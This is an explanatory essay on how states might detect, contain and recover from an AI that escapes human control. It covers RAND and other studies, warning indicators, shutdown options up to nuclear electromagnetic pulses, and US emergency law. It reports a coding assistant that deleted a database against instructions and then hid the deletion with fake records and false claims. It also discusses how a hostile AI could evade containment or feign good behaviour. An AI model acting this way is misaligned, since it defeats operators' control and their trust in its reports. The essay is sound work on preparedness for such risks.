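# How states would respond to an existential threat from advanced AI

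## What would an existential threat from AI look like to a government?

Computer scientists have worried since the middle of the twentieth century that people might build a machine they could not control. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility. Most work since then has been about preventing this by building artificial intelligence (AI) that does what its makers intend. If prevention failed, and an advanced AI system acted against human control and threatened human survival, government officials would have to decide whether to disconnect networks, cut power to data centres, warn rival states, or wait for better information. No state has ever been in that position, so any prediction of what states would do has to rely on indirect evidence and begin with what officials would see.

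### Loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, provides a common starting point. It defines loss of control as a situation in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Because of the second condition, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) that ignores an instruction does not meet the definition if its owner can then switch it off.

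Other definitions are much broader. A US Senate bill of September 2025 counts a system as out of control when, among other things, it behaves contrary to human instruction or operates beyond its intended scope. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, cites the bill and describes a case that arguably meets its test. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database after repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records that masked the deletion. The case does not meet Bengio's definition, because people contained the damage quickly. The difference would matter a good deal if a legislature ever tied emergency powers to loss of control, because a definition that covers every misbehaving program would be useless for deciding when to invoke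 them.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) uses "rogue AI" to mean a system responsible for a loss of control. A rogue AI counts as hostile when it works against human efforts to stop it. An existential threat is a threat of human extinction or of humans permanently losing power over the future. Many conceivable losses of control would be expensive, or even deadly, but fall well short of an existential threat.

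Experts disagree about whether AI could pose an existential threat. Some of those cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* think extinction is plausible. Others think that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. A system would need the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use it, and a deployment that gives it the necessary access. The report concluded that existing systems showed early signs of the capabilities, but not at the level required. However, it was published in February 2026, months before the public learned that AI agents had broken into real organisations' computers.

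### What an AI would need to threaten human survival

In 2025, Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, and two colleagues, Lathrop and Moon, tried to work out how an AI could cause human extinction. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, leaving aside whether it would try.

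*Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer's Scientific American essay about the study, describes three possible routes to human extinction. Nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because people are too numerous and dispersed. Engineered pathogens might, but a disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The third route is the mass production of industrial greenhouse gases far stronger than carbon dioxide. A few hundred megatons, less than the mass of plastic people make every year, would be enough to make the planet uninhabitable.

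From this work Vermeer takes three conditions for an AI that threatens human survival:

- It is deeply integrated with key systems, so that it can affect the physical world as well as computers.
- It can survive and function without human maintainers.
- It has goals that lead it to endanger people on a large scale.

The Scientific American essay adds a fourth requirement, which is that the AI must be able to persuade people to help it and to hide its actions for long enough. The RAND team concluded that an AI lacking any of the four would fail.

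Officials could check some of these conditions but not others. A ministry can find out which power grids and chemical plants run on AI. It could probably also tell whether robots had taken over the repair work, since factories and power stations are hard to hide. But firms might bring about both conditions for ordinary commercial reasons, so neither would prove that anything was wrong. A system's goals are much harder to observe, and a system that met the fourth condition would be hiding them from the people investigating it. A government could therefore know for years that it was vulnerable without knowing whether it was under threat.

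The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the study, objects that the question is too narrow. It argues that once people have permanently lost control, an AI could carry out its plan over any length of time. It adds that low technology would be enough, since past genocides show what a ruler can do to a population it already controls. The objection seems right about timing. Several of the obstacles that the RAND team found, such as international monitoring and isolated survivors, assume that people can still resist. If the objection is right, the emergency begins when people lose control, possibly long before anyone dies. However, the objection does not show that an AI could take control.

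### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of loss of control: adversarial, in which an AI system intentionally undermines human control, and accidental, in which control fails for structural reasons. For example, a society might depend on AI for so long that it loses the skills to manage without it. Or many AI systems might compete for electricity, or for money in financial markets, and exhaust the supply before anyone could intervene.

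Accidental and adversarial cases need different remedies. An accidental failure stops when somebody breaks the connection that drives it, so it suits circuit-breakers, which are automatic, quickly reversible interruptions that engineers prepare beforehand, like trading halts on stock exchanges. An adversary adapts, so for adversarial cases Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of escalating measures that officials keep in place until they have verified that the threat is over. He also separates cases where regaining control is "extremely costly" from those where it is "impossible." A state can write a response plan for the former, but for the latter the only useful work is done earlier, by making infrastructure harder for an AI to seize.

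Vermeer writes that none of his team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident, though he also thinks someone might unintentionally create an AI with all four abilities. His claim covers only extinction. Humans could also lose power permanently by slowly coming to depend on AI, even if no system had a hostile goal, and a government would find it very hard to say when that had become an emergency. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds the possibility that people deliberately release a highly autonomous system.

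### From detection to recovery

Gruetzemacher's steps for handling an incident follow the routine of computer-security teams: detection, verification, containment, threat neutralisation and recovery. In the middle of this sequence, a government must also establish who or what is responsible (attribution), and someone with the authority to act must decide how to respond.

Officials might know little as a threat develops. In a hypothetical case, a company uses AI agents to buy electricity and computing time for its data centres. An engineer at a cloud provider notices forty customer accounts that rent processors and pay on time, but that she cannot trace to any person. She closes them, and the next morning similar accounts open at two other providers.

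She has detected something that could be a billing fault, a fraud, or the visible part of a much larger problem. Whether her report reaches a government depends partly on luck. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found that detection relies on developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. Models may also behave differently when tested, and there may be nobody monitoring the ones that anyone can download and modify.

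The national cybersecurity agency now tries to verify the report by asking the electricity company for its AI agents' logs, which look normal. But normal logs are weak evidence when the suspect system could have written them. The coding assistant of 2025 fabricated records and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the database.

Attribution is even harder, because the traces on the network could look the same whether a criminal gang, a foreign intelligence service or an employee with a stolen password was renting the processors, or the agents were acting with nobody directing them. The right response depends heavily on which it is. If the agents are acting alone, the foreign state under suspicion may be another victim and a necessary partner. A person might also have instructed the system to evade control and then lost control of it.

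Suppose an agency asks a minister to approve disconnecting four data centres, one of which holds the records of several hospitals. She can estimate the harm the order would do, but not the harm of waiting a day, which may be nothing or may lose the last chance to act with little disruption. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, so she has no rule to follow.

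Suppose the minister gives the order. In Gruetzemacher's account, containment means denying the AI the things it needs to operate: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The AI can survive under containment, as long as it can't act freely. The four centres shut down and no new accounts are opened, but no one can tell whether copies are running in another country, where her order has no force. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices.

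Neutralisation means removing the AI so that the authorities can safely lift the containment measures. If the incident was an accident, engineers may only need to disable whatever linked the agents together. A hostile AI could have left dormant copies on ordinary devices, or could persuade someone to restart it. Gruetzemacher argues that if officials reconnect everything without neutralising the threat, they return to the conditions that existed before containment, despite the harm the disconnection has already done. Yet even after a week without activity, officials may be unable to tell whether the AI is dormant or deleted. They still have to begin recovery at some point, because the disconnection does more harm every day, for example by keeping hospitals from their records.

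Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework and argues that a response should work even when both go badly, partly because some losses of control might happen faster than people can make decisions. That is reasonable to ask of a circuit-breaker that resets in an hour, but much harder to ask of a minister whose order would black out a city.

### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have an older method for acting before they are certain. American analysts developed indications and warning during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and troop deployments. An indicator is a development that analysts decide in advance to watch for, and an indication is evidence that it is happening. Tanks moving towards a border might be a listed indicator for years. A photograph of them on the road is an indication, and it can trigger a response that planners have already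 written.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues apply the method to AI with seven indicators:

- scheming, or the covert pursuit of goals behind an appearance of obedience
- manipulation of vulnerable users or operators
- deception
- self-preserving behaviour, such as avoiding shutdown
- unauthorised acquisition of resources
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an objective that its makers never intended
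- drift in a model's behaviour over time

The untraceable accounts in the invented case would fall under resource acquisition. The list comes with a scale of warning levels. At level 0, nobody has observed any of the indicators. Level 1 covers behaviour seen only in research, level 2 isolated incidents in deployed products, and level 3 a consistent pattern across several deployments. Level 4 combines widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, control mechanisms have broken down and corrective measures do not work.

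It is unclear whether level 4 of the scale requires all of its conditions or any one of them. If any one is enough, a single deleted database puts the world at level 4, because the case involved concealment and measurable harm, and the study links it to three indicators. If all are required, the case is an isolated incident at level 2. Level 5 describes a disaster already under way, so a warning at that stage would come too late to be much use.

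Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven indicators have appeared in experiments, academic research or deployed products. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) are more cautious about similar evidence in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They graded 19 studies of eight properties, including deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible", which is a rating of the evidence's quality and not an estimate of probability. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour outside the laboratory, and the two on replication had conflicting results. The systems tested dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the grade does not cover newer ones. Better experiments may not resolve the uncertainty, because realistic tests of the most dangerous abilities might be irresponsible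 to run. For example, nobody should let an AI spread across the open internet to test whether it can replicate.

### Five kinds of evidence

Any forecast of what governments would do has the same difficulty, because nobody can stage the event. There are five kinds of indirect evidence.

Plans and laws show what officials have prepared and who may give which order. They are weak evidence of how a government would act, because a cabinet may ignore its plan or improvise without one, and some plans are secret. Still, a missing legal power or an untested procedure can delay a response by hours, and outsiders can often identify these gaps from public documents.

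Real incidents, such as those of 2026, show how companies and agencies acted under time pressure with real systems. But the people involved did not face a threat to human survival. The record is also skewed because it includes only incidents that somebody noticed. Uuk and colleagues caution that the most severe losses of control may be impossible to detect or attribute.

Tabletop exercises, in which participants play decision-makers in an invented crisis, can test how people respond to the extreme case. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a series of these exercises. In the scenario, as RAND describes it, AI controls robots, drones and the control systems for water and power. Participants prioritized rapid technical analysis, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan made before the crisis. Exercises are good at exposing such needs, and two run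 by the Institute for Security and Technology exposed a gap in knowledge about what a loss of control would involve. Exercises are much worse at predicting a final decision, because no lives are at stake and the designers choose what the AI can do.

Historical emergencies, unlike exercises, show what governments do when the stakes are real. In wars and epidemics, governments have knowingly accepted deaths and disruption, and historians can often reconstruct what they knew at the time. But these precedents are imperfect because an AI might be able to read the government's plans, which a virus cannot do, and might lack the capital, leadership and fear of loss that an enemy state has. The choice of precedents also strongly influences the conclusion.

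In opinion experiments, researchers give randomly chosen groups versions of a story that differ in, for example, the number of expected deaths, and compare the groups' answers. Of the five methods, only this one can isolate the effect of a single consideration. But respondents face no consequences for their answers, and very few will ever have the authority to order a shutdown.

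## What could a government do to stop a hostile AI, and would it work?

The minister in the invented case had four data centres to disconnect. If a hostile AI had spread further, her government would have to consider much larger measures, such as cutting off a region's networks or power. Researchers have even examined exploding nuclear weapons in space. Nobody has used any of these measures against a hostile AI, and nobody could safely rehearse the largest ones, so the evidence on whether they would work consists of engineering estimates, analogies with power grids and stock exchanges, and the judgement of a few researchers. The estimates are firmest about human infrastructure, such as the number of undersea cables. Whether most of the measures would work depends on what an AI could do in response, and the estimates are much weaker about that.

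### What a hostile AI depends on

An AI is software, so it needs computers to run on and electricity to run them. Gruetzemacher builds his framework on dependencies like these. Containment would deny an AI five kinds of infrastructure, which he ranks roughly by how much people would be harmed if a government shut each one down. From least to most harmful, they are data centres, networks, robots, production and power. An AI that lost any of the five could not function on a global scale, but some of them would be enough on their own to keep it running in one region.

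Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that even a superintelligence could not get round every measure, because it has to work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, a processor without power cannot run any program, however intelligent. This seems right, but officials may not be able to find the right processors in time, and people may not be able to live with the consequences of switching them off.

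Gruetzemacher sorts containment measures into three classes by how much infrastructure they disrupt. He proposes different measures for a hostile AI than for an accidental loss of control.

| Class | Scale of disruption | Against a hostile AI | In an accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single facility | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Automatic kill switches, closed test environments, points where a person must approve |
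| 1 | Serious restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying the AI computing power, international coordination | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, division of national networks, emergency control of computing power |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, separation of infrastructure that crosses borders |

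He admits that the boundaries between the classes are blurred, but he expects a sharp jump between Class 0 and Class 1. An AI that has spread beyond one data centre probably consists of many copies working together, so closing two or three buildings is unlikely to be enough. By this reasoning, the invented minister has an unusually easy problem.

The right class of response to a hostile AI depends on how capable it is and how deeply it has embedded itself in infrastructure. A very capable system that has only just escaped control may still depend on a few machines that investigators can identify. Gruetzemacher describes this as a short window in which fairly limited measures might still work. A swarm of much less capable agents could be harder to remove if they had already copied themselves across cloud services and household devices. The worst case is a system that is both capable and embedded,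 since it would have prepared for the measures against it. An order to close one cloud region, for instance, could end an incident in its first hours but achieve very little a week later.

### Automatic breakers and deliberate escalation

Trading halts are one model for the circuit-breakers that Gruetzemacher recommends for accidents. Others are power grids, which disconnect equipment when the frequency of the current leaves its safe range, and nuclear reactors, which have rapid shutdown systems. He wants AI circuit-breakers at the level of the single facility, the country and the world. They should also fail safe, so that the system disconnects if a breaker is damaged or tampered with.

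A weakness of the analogy is that nobody has a measurement for loss of control comparable to a market price or a power grid's frequency. Trading halts work because everyone agrees on what a price is and how far it may fall, and engineers can measure a grid's frequency many times a second. It is much harder to say what a breaker should measure to detect dangerous interactions between AI agents. Limits on particular things, such as how many decisions an automated system may make per minute, seem more practical. Gruetzemacher himself calls the distinction between circuit-breakers and escalation underdeveloped and says that a usable version needs much more work.

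He instead recommends gradual escalation against a hostile AI. Officials first isolate particular systems, then disrupt networks, and shut down infrastructure only if that fails. Each step needs approval from a higher level of government. He takes this approach from Cold War nuclear strategy, where gradual steps were supposed to show resolve and give the opponent chances to back down. Here the steps are meant to keep the response proportionate and make a senior official take responsibility for each one.

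That change of purpose creates a difficulty, because climbing the ladder still sends signals, even unintended ones. A hostile AI that saw its first systems go offline could infer that officials had noticed it, and it would have until the next step to respond. Such a pause may prevent a war with another state, but it may only waste time against an adversary that can act faster than a cabinet can meet. But a government that skipped the lower steps would risk doing enormous harm over a false alarm. How fast to climb therefore depends on how quickly the AI is spreading, which officials may not know.

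Circuit-breakers are also easier to prepare than escalation. Gruetzemacher thinks that firms and regulators could install them now with little political opposition. Escalation needs plans and powers at the level of national security, and politicians will have to justify asking for the authority to turn off the country's networks.

### Why Class 2 accepts a catastrophe

Class 2 means shutting down electricity and industrial production over a wide area at short notice. Without power, hospitals lose their equipment once the backup runs out, pumps stop supplying water, and food spoils or stays in warehouses. Gruetzemacher expects such a shutdown to affect billions of people and considers catastrophic harm nearly certain. He thinks even losing digital infrastructure for days could cause severe shortages, because supply chains depend on it so heavily. Losing natural gas in winter would be particularly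 dangerous in cold countries.

The case for accepting all this is that a catastrophe from which people can recover is a smaller loss than extinction or the permanent loss of human control, if those are the only alternatives. Gruetzemacher therefore puts Class 2 at the top of the ladder, for when humanity is about to lose power over its future. His general rule is that the threshold for using a class of measures should roughly match the damage they would do.

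The rule needs to be applied carefully, because damage already done is a poor guide to this kind of threat. A hostile AI that was quietly gaining control of infrastructure might have harmed hardly anyone by the time it became almost impossible to stop. A government that waited for as much damage as a blackout causes would then act too late. It would have to rely on forecasts of the damage instead, which are the least reliable evidence it has.

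Gruetzemacher also asks for extremely confident verification before anyone orders a Class 2 shutdown, and he concedes that officials may not get it quickly. This conflicts with the requirement that the danger be imminent, because by the time it looks imminent enough, there may be too little time to verify it. He therefore treats Class 2 as a last resort. He also raises the possibility of a standing protocol, under which infrastructure operators would shut down their systems by default if they could not reach anyone in charge. Such a protocol could work even after an AI had disabled the government's communications. But storms and cyberattacks also disable communications, and a false alarm would cause the catastrophe that the high threshold is meant to prevent. Gruetzemacher makes much the same objection to automatic breakers in general at this level, and would allow them only with extreme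 thresholds.

Investing in resilience, such as food supplies that can withstand a long blackout, would make a shutdown less deadly and leaders more willing to order one. They would still be uncertain whether the shutdown had stopped the AI.

### Shutting down a data centre

The measures most likely to work are local. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) consider what governments would need to stop AI development by agreement, and they add a short appendix on emergencies. They judge that an AI running only in data centres would be technically fairly straightforward to shut down by disconnecting the buildings from the network or turning off their power.

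To shut down a hostile AI, a government needs to know beforehand where the relevant computers are and which of them the AI is using. It also needs the legal right to switch those computers off and a way of doing so that the AI cannot block. Governments won't necessarily have any of this in place, and one that doesn't know where its AI chips are will have to begin the emergency by looking for them.

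Barnett and colleagues grade a long list of preparations by technological readiness. "High" means that there is no technological obstacle, "medium" that putting the idea into practice would take significant effort, and "low" that there is not even a working prototype. They grade these as high:

- tracking shipments of AI chips through manufacturers and distributors
- inspecting data centres periodically and monitoring them continuously
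- installing controls at data centres, including kill switches for the chips

Concentrating AI computing in a few declared data centres and working out which data centres need monitoring both get a medium grade. Chips that can securely report their location, chips that enforce limits on their own use, and the monitoring of consumer computers all get a low grade.

The grades are fairly encouraging for known data centres and discouraging for everything else, but a high grade doesn't mean that any government has done the work. Barnett and colleagues stress that authorities must build these capabilities before they need them, and that tracking AI hardware will only get harder with delay. Any chips that reach unrecorded owners in the meantime will have to be found later.

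Governments that wait for an emergency before acting would probably lack the tools to handle it, since those tools take years to prepare. This is a problem for "Last-minute Wake-up," a plan that Barnett and colleagues describe, in which world leaders do little until AI has already caused substantial harm. They then deal with the emergency and set up worldwide monitoring of computing power. Barnett and colleagues suspect that an emergency may be necessary before governments take the danger seriously, which is plausible.

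Gruetzemacher gives examples of how engineers might secure the off switch. Large power plants and grids could keep a physical means of rapid shutdown that no cyberattack could bypass, and restarting the equipment would require two people to authenticate themselves in person. Autonomous robots could have hardware that stops them from working unless they regularly receive cryptographic authorisation from infrastructure under human control. None of these measures requires anyone to outthink the AI during the crisis. He presents them as examples of assumptions that experts would still need to sharpen.

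Other preparations would slow an AI's spread. Barnett and colleagues suggest that cloud companies, online financial services and platforms for hiring freelance workers should verify their customers' identities. In the invented case, such checks at every provider would have made it harder to reopen the untraceable accounts elsewhere, though someone willing to lend their identity could still get around them.

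Finding the AI remains the hardest part. In the optimistic case, investigators trace it to a few data centres and close them, but copies could instead be running on large numbers of personal computers without their owners' knowledge. Barnett and colleagues say that tracking down all these copies could be effectively impossible. They suggest further research into shutting down parts of the electrical grid, weapons that disable electronics over a wide area, and pervasive cyber weapons, but they don't know whether any of these would work.

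### Nuclear explosions in space

Vermeer considers what could be done when local measures are no longer enough. He looks for options that could reach the whole world and that the United States could carry out alone and at short notice. He excludes physical strikes on power stations or computing facilities because he judges them too hard to carry out on a global scale. He also excludes attempts to deter the AI or bargain with it. He assumes the government has already established that a hostile AI is spreading across the world and poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger. His doubts about the options are more telling because this assumption sets aside the difficulties of verification and attribution.

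Vermeer's most extreme option is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), a burst of electromagnetic energy from a nuclear explosion high above the ground. The pulse's first component, E1, is extremely fast and induces high voltages in wires and circuits. A later component, E3, is slower and can severely damage power lines and the equipment attached to them. He concentrates on E1 because it is the most likely to destroy computers directly.

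He relies mainly on a 2010 technical report on the American power grid by Savage, Gilbert and Radasky. The standard assumption is that the E1 field peaks at 50,000 volts per metre at ground level. In a conductor one centimetre long, this induces 50,000 × 0.01 = 500 volts, which could permanently damage small electronic components. Longer wires collect more energy, so a device on a long cable is more vulnerable. Above a certain size, a more powerful bomb hardly increases the peak field.

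Buildings weaken the pulse considerably. A windowless building with metal siding provides about 20 decibels of shielding, which reduces the field inside to a tenth, or 5,000 volts per metre. The same one-centimetre conductor would then receive about 50 volts. Concrete and masonry provide less shielding than metal, but still a significant amount. Many modern devices also have some protection against static electricity, which would help, though it is hard to predict how much. Large data centres, the obvious targets, may be among the better shielded buildings. Vermeer concludes that nobody can know the effect without setting off a pulse.

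Vermeer estimates that it would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations to cover an area the size of the contiguous United States with a pulse above 75 per cent of peak strength. The weapon generally has to explode less than 100 kilometres up to produce fields close to the peak. The pulse might then affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area would receive less than half the peak strength, and only about 100,000 square kilometres would receive more than 75 per cent. The contiguous United States covers about 8 million square kilometres, so dividing by 100,000 gives 80 detonations, which is within Vermeer's range.

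For a global attack, he supposes that it would be enough to cover a tenth of the world's land:

- The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, and a tenth of that is 15 million.
- One detonation covers 100,000 square kilometres at high strength.
- 15,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 150 detonations.

The one-tenth figure is Vermeer's illustration, not a finding about where computers are. If weaker fields did enough damage, fewer explosions would be needed. If the AI could run anywhere, the calculation for all land gives 1,500 explosions. They also could not all happen at once, because each one ionises the atmosphere, which must recover before the next can work properly. Nobody knows how long that would take.

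Even if a government had enough suitable weapons and could deliver them, the pulse would help only if it hurt the AI more than the people fighting it. It could destroy the communications and power those people need for the rest of the response. If the AI had shielded robots or protected backups, the attack might leave people worse off relative to it than before.

The most serious objection is that other nuclear powers might mistake the attack for the start of a war. Their warning systems would detect American missile launches and then nuclear explosions that crippled their infrastructure, as they would expect in a first strike. Vermeer writes that without communication among states and some credible signal of intent, the attack "would look exactly like a preemptive nuclear strike", and that even partner nations might retaliate. The need to space out the explosions increases this risk, because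 a government that misread the first few would have time to respond before the rest.

A phone call to Moscow or Beijing might not be enough to explain a nuclear strike against a rogue AI. A state planning a real first strike would have good reason to give the same explanation, and the other side would have minutes to decide whether to believe it. The explanation would be far more credible if the other governments had already seen evidence of the threat and agreed to the plan. But then the option would no longer be unilateral, and governments that could agree on this could probably also agree to turn off their own data centres, which would be much safer than a nuclear strike.

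A pulse would also add little to what governments can already do. If officials know where the AI is running, they can cut the power to those buildings, as Vermeer points out. If they don't, they would need hundreds of explosions to cover enough ground. A pulse might work better against power grids than against computers, but a government can switch its own grid off, and back on, without a nuclear weapon. The only thing a pulse adds is the ability to black out countries that have not agreed to it, which might retaliate. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would be met at once, and doubts that a pulse is a viable option.

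### Shutting down the internet

A government could try to shut down the internet to keep a hostile AI from using it to copy itself and coordinate the copies. A shutdown would also interrupt banking, traffic control, public safety, military functions and many of the systems that run power and water. The internet has no single off switch, because engineers built it to keep working when parts of it fail. Vermeer examines three places where a government might intervene.

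The first is routing. The internet consists of many separate networks that announce to neighbouring networks which addresses they can reach, and traffic follows those announcements. Vermeer puts the number of networks at about 200,000. A much smaller group of very large companies, known as Tier 1 providers, runs the backbone that connects them. If nearly all of these companies stopped routing traffic at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But there is no published list of them, and most are probably outside the United States. Washington would need to control foreign and domestic companies at the same time, and automatic monitoring systems would probably start to undo the change. If it could compel only the American companies, it might cut the United States off from the rest of the world without shutting down the internet globally.

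The domain name system looks easier to shut down. It translates the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. At the top of the system are 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 installations around the world. Nine of the organisations have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The American government could plausibly get all 12 to cooperate. However, many other servers keep their own copies of the information, and Vermeer estimates that it would be about a day before most lookups failed. A capable AI might also manage well enough without the system, which exists because people cannot remember long numbers. So although this option has the best chance of being carried out, it is one of the least likely to stop the AI.

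The remaining option is to disconnect the internet physically, at the exchange points where networks meet and the places where undersea cables come ashore. Vermeer's figures, mostly from mid-2025, show the scale of the task. The non-profit Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchange points, and a second database lists more than 1,000 where at least two networks connect. Over 600 undersea cables, including planned ones, carry more than 99 per cent of the traffic between continents. Large technology companies also have private links that bypass the public exchanges, and satellites would keep working even if every cable were cut. A full disconnection would require thousands of people at hundreds of sites and the agreement of nearly every country. Vermeer considers it physically impossible to do this quickly enough to be useful.

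A partial disconnection is more realistic. Traffic is concentrated, so losing a few of the busiest exchanges and cables would disrupt most of it. Gruetzemacher likewise argues that a network shutdown can be useful without being complete, although he expects an AI could still spread somewhat. Its usefulness would depend on timing. While an AI is still copying itself, slower connections could give people time to close the data centres it already occupies. Once it has capable copies in many countries, each might carry on locally, and the shutdown's main effect could be to stop people in those countries from talking to each other.

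Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. Somebody would still have to remove it, and Vermeer notes that they would have to organise the work without the internet.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer's last option is to send other AI systems after the hostile one. He describes two versions, neither of which exists. The first, which he credits to his RAND colleague Edward Geist, is "digital vermin", self-copying programs that would occupy computers and use up processing power, leaving less for the hostile AI. The second is a hunter/killer AI that would look for the hostile system on infected machines and delete it.

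Both would need to break into computers and stay there, which Vermeer assumes is achievable because the hostile AI would presumably have the same ability. The vermin would also have to keep changing themselves to compete with a more sophisticated opponent. Ideally they would contain a kill switch so that people could get rid of them afterwards. But the hostile AI might discover the switch and use it first, so Vermeer treats it as optional, though a government that left it out would not know how to remove the vermin.

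A more fundamental problem is that the hunter/killer AI may not be able to both beat the hostile system and stay under human control. The hostile AI acts without waiting for permission, so a hunter that has to ask a person before every important action will probably be too slow. If it does not have to ask, its makers are trusting it to do what they want, during a crisis that began when another powerful system did not do what people wanted. Restricting which tools it may use or which computers it may enter leads to the same dilemma.

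Vermeer suggests that a restricted hunter AI might beat an unrestricted hostile one if it had enough of an advantage in resources. A government could give the hunter whole data centres, while the hostile AI would have to steal computing power from scattered machines as people tried to stop it. This assumes that capability depends mostly on computing power and that the hostile AI has not taken over large data centres of its own.

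Gruetzemacher agrees that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target, although he peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so his agreement is less independent than it looks. But he would use the hunter later than Vermeer does. Vermeer's illustration of a layered response starts with AI tools, then disrupts the internet, and keeps HEMP as the last resort. Gruetzemacher would first contain the hostile AI by closing data centres and networks, because this immediately cuts off what it needs, which a hunter does not do. He would then use the hunter to remove what is left.

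Either order has drawbacks. If the hunter goes first, the networks must stay open while it works, so the hostile AI can keep using them too. If containment comes first, the shutdown may take away the data centres that were supposed to give the hunter its advantage, and the disconnected networks will limit where it can go. Officials might have to reconnect one section at a time and send the hunter into each. That sounds feasible for a company's network, but it would be very slow for a whole country.

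Vermeer calls AI tools highly speculative but still rates them as more likely to work than a nuclear pulse or an internet shutdown, which reflects the weakness of those alternatives as much as the strength of the tools. He concludes overall that existing technical measures may offer no effective answer to an AI that has spread around the world, even if the threat is clear and the authorities will accept great damage. But he considered only actions with worldwide reach that one country could take alone and without time to prepare. He thinks governments that had coordinated beforehand could make many fast local and national responses. These would be the data-centre shutdowns that Barnett and colleagues consider fairly straightforward, repeated in many places at about the same time.

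### Containment without an end date

If the measures stop the AI from acting freely, the government then has to decide when to lift them. Lifting them before it has neutralised the AI would bring the danger back.

After an accident, engineers can restart each system in a restricted "safe mode" and check its behaviour before allowing it more freedom. These checks are less reliable with a hostile AI, because a system trying to survive would have good reason to behave well while contained. So officials would learn little from each additional month without an incident, even as the pressure to reconnect the system grew.

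Gruetzemacher sees only one sure way to keep the threat neutralised, which is to leave some or all of the containment measures in place indefinitely. The authorities might restore electricity but keep computers disconnected from each other, including those in people's homes. If they had originally cut the power and left the networks alone, they could disable the networks before turning the power back on. Restoring power would bring back lighting, refrigeration and much of medicine, but not an economy that depends on the internet. The government would also have to enforce the ban on connections for years against people with ordinary reasons for wanting to connect.

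Ending such a ban safely would require replacing all the network equipment and computers. Gruetzemacher thinks this could give nearly complete confidence that the AI was gone, but he doubts anyone would do it unless the damage was already close to existential. Replacement would also be difficult after a Class 2 shutdown, the most drastic kind of response, because the factories that make computers would have stopped too.

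The length of the shutdown therefore matters as much as its severity. A hospital can run on generators for a few days but not for a year, and a minister who approves a blackout may not know how long it will last. She also does not fully control its length, because an AI that has spread across borders has to stay contained in every country it has reached. A government that reconnects early, because it has run out of food or never believed in the threat, could undo the work of the others.

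## What plans and legal powers do governments have?

Private companies own most of the data centres and networks that a government might want to switch off in an AI emergency. Containment would therefore usually begin with an official ordering a company to act, and the company would have to obey only if a law already gave the official that power. Most of these laws are public, but the courts have not settled how they apply to an AI system that nobody controls.

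### Emergency powers in American law

In late 2026 the United States had no federal law written for shutting down an AI that had escaped human control. Congress had not agreed on a federal framework for AI, so state laws and general-purpose statutes governed it, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A president would have to adapt powers that Congress created for other purposes.

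Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing to an off switch for networks. If the US president proclaims a war, a disaster or some other national emergency, he may close radio stations, which arguably include mobile phone masts. He may close wired networks, which probably include the fibre-optic cables that carry most internet traffic, only after proclaiming a state or threat of war involving the United States. Congress added this power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor.

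A rogue AI that acts for no country is not obviously a threat of war. A president might proclaim one anyway, and a court would probably hesitate to overrule him in the first few hours. Even then, section 706 covers communications, so it might let him cut a data centre's connections but probably not stop the processors inside.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, once he has declared a national emergency over a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. He could use it to freeze a foreign account from which an AI was paying for servers, or to stop American cloud companies from selling computing time to suspicious foreign customers. In January 2021 Donald Trump used the act to order the Commerce Department to write rules for checking the identity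 of foreign cloud customers. But the act gives the president little power over an American company's AI that runs on American servers for American users.

Export controls are quicker to apply. The Commerce Department needs only a letter to forbid a company to send a technology abroad or share it with foreign nationals in the United States. In June 2026 the department applied export controls to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. An article by lawyers on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes governments' grounds for ordering such shutdowns as "muddled and fragmented."

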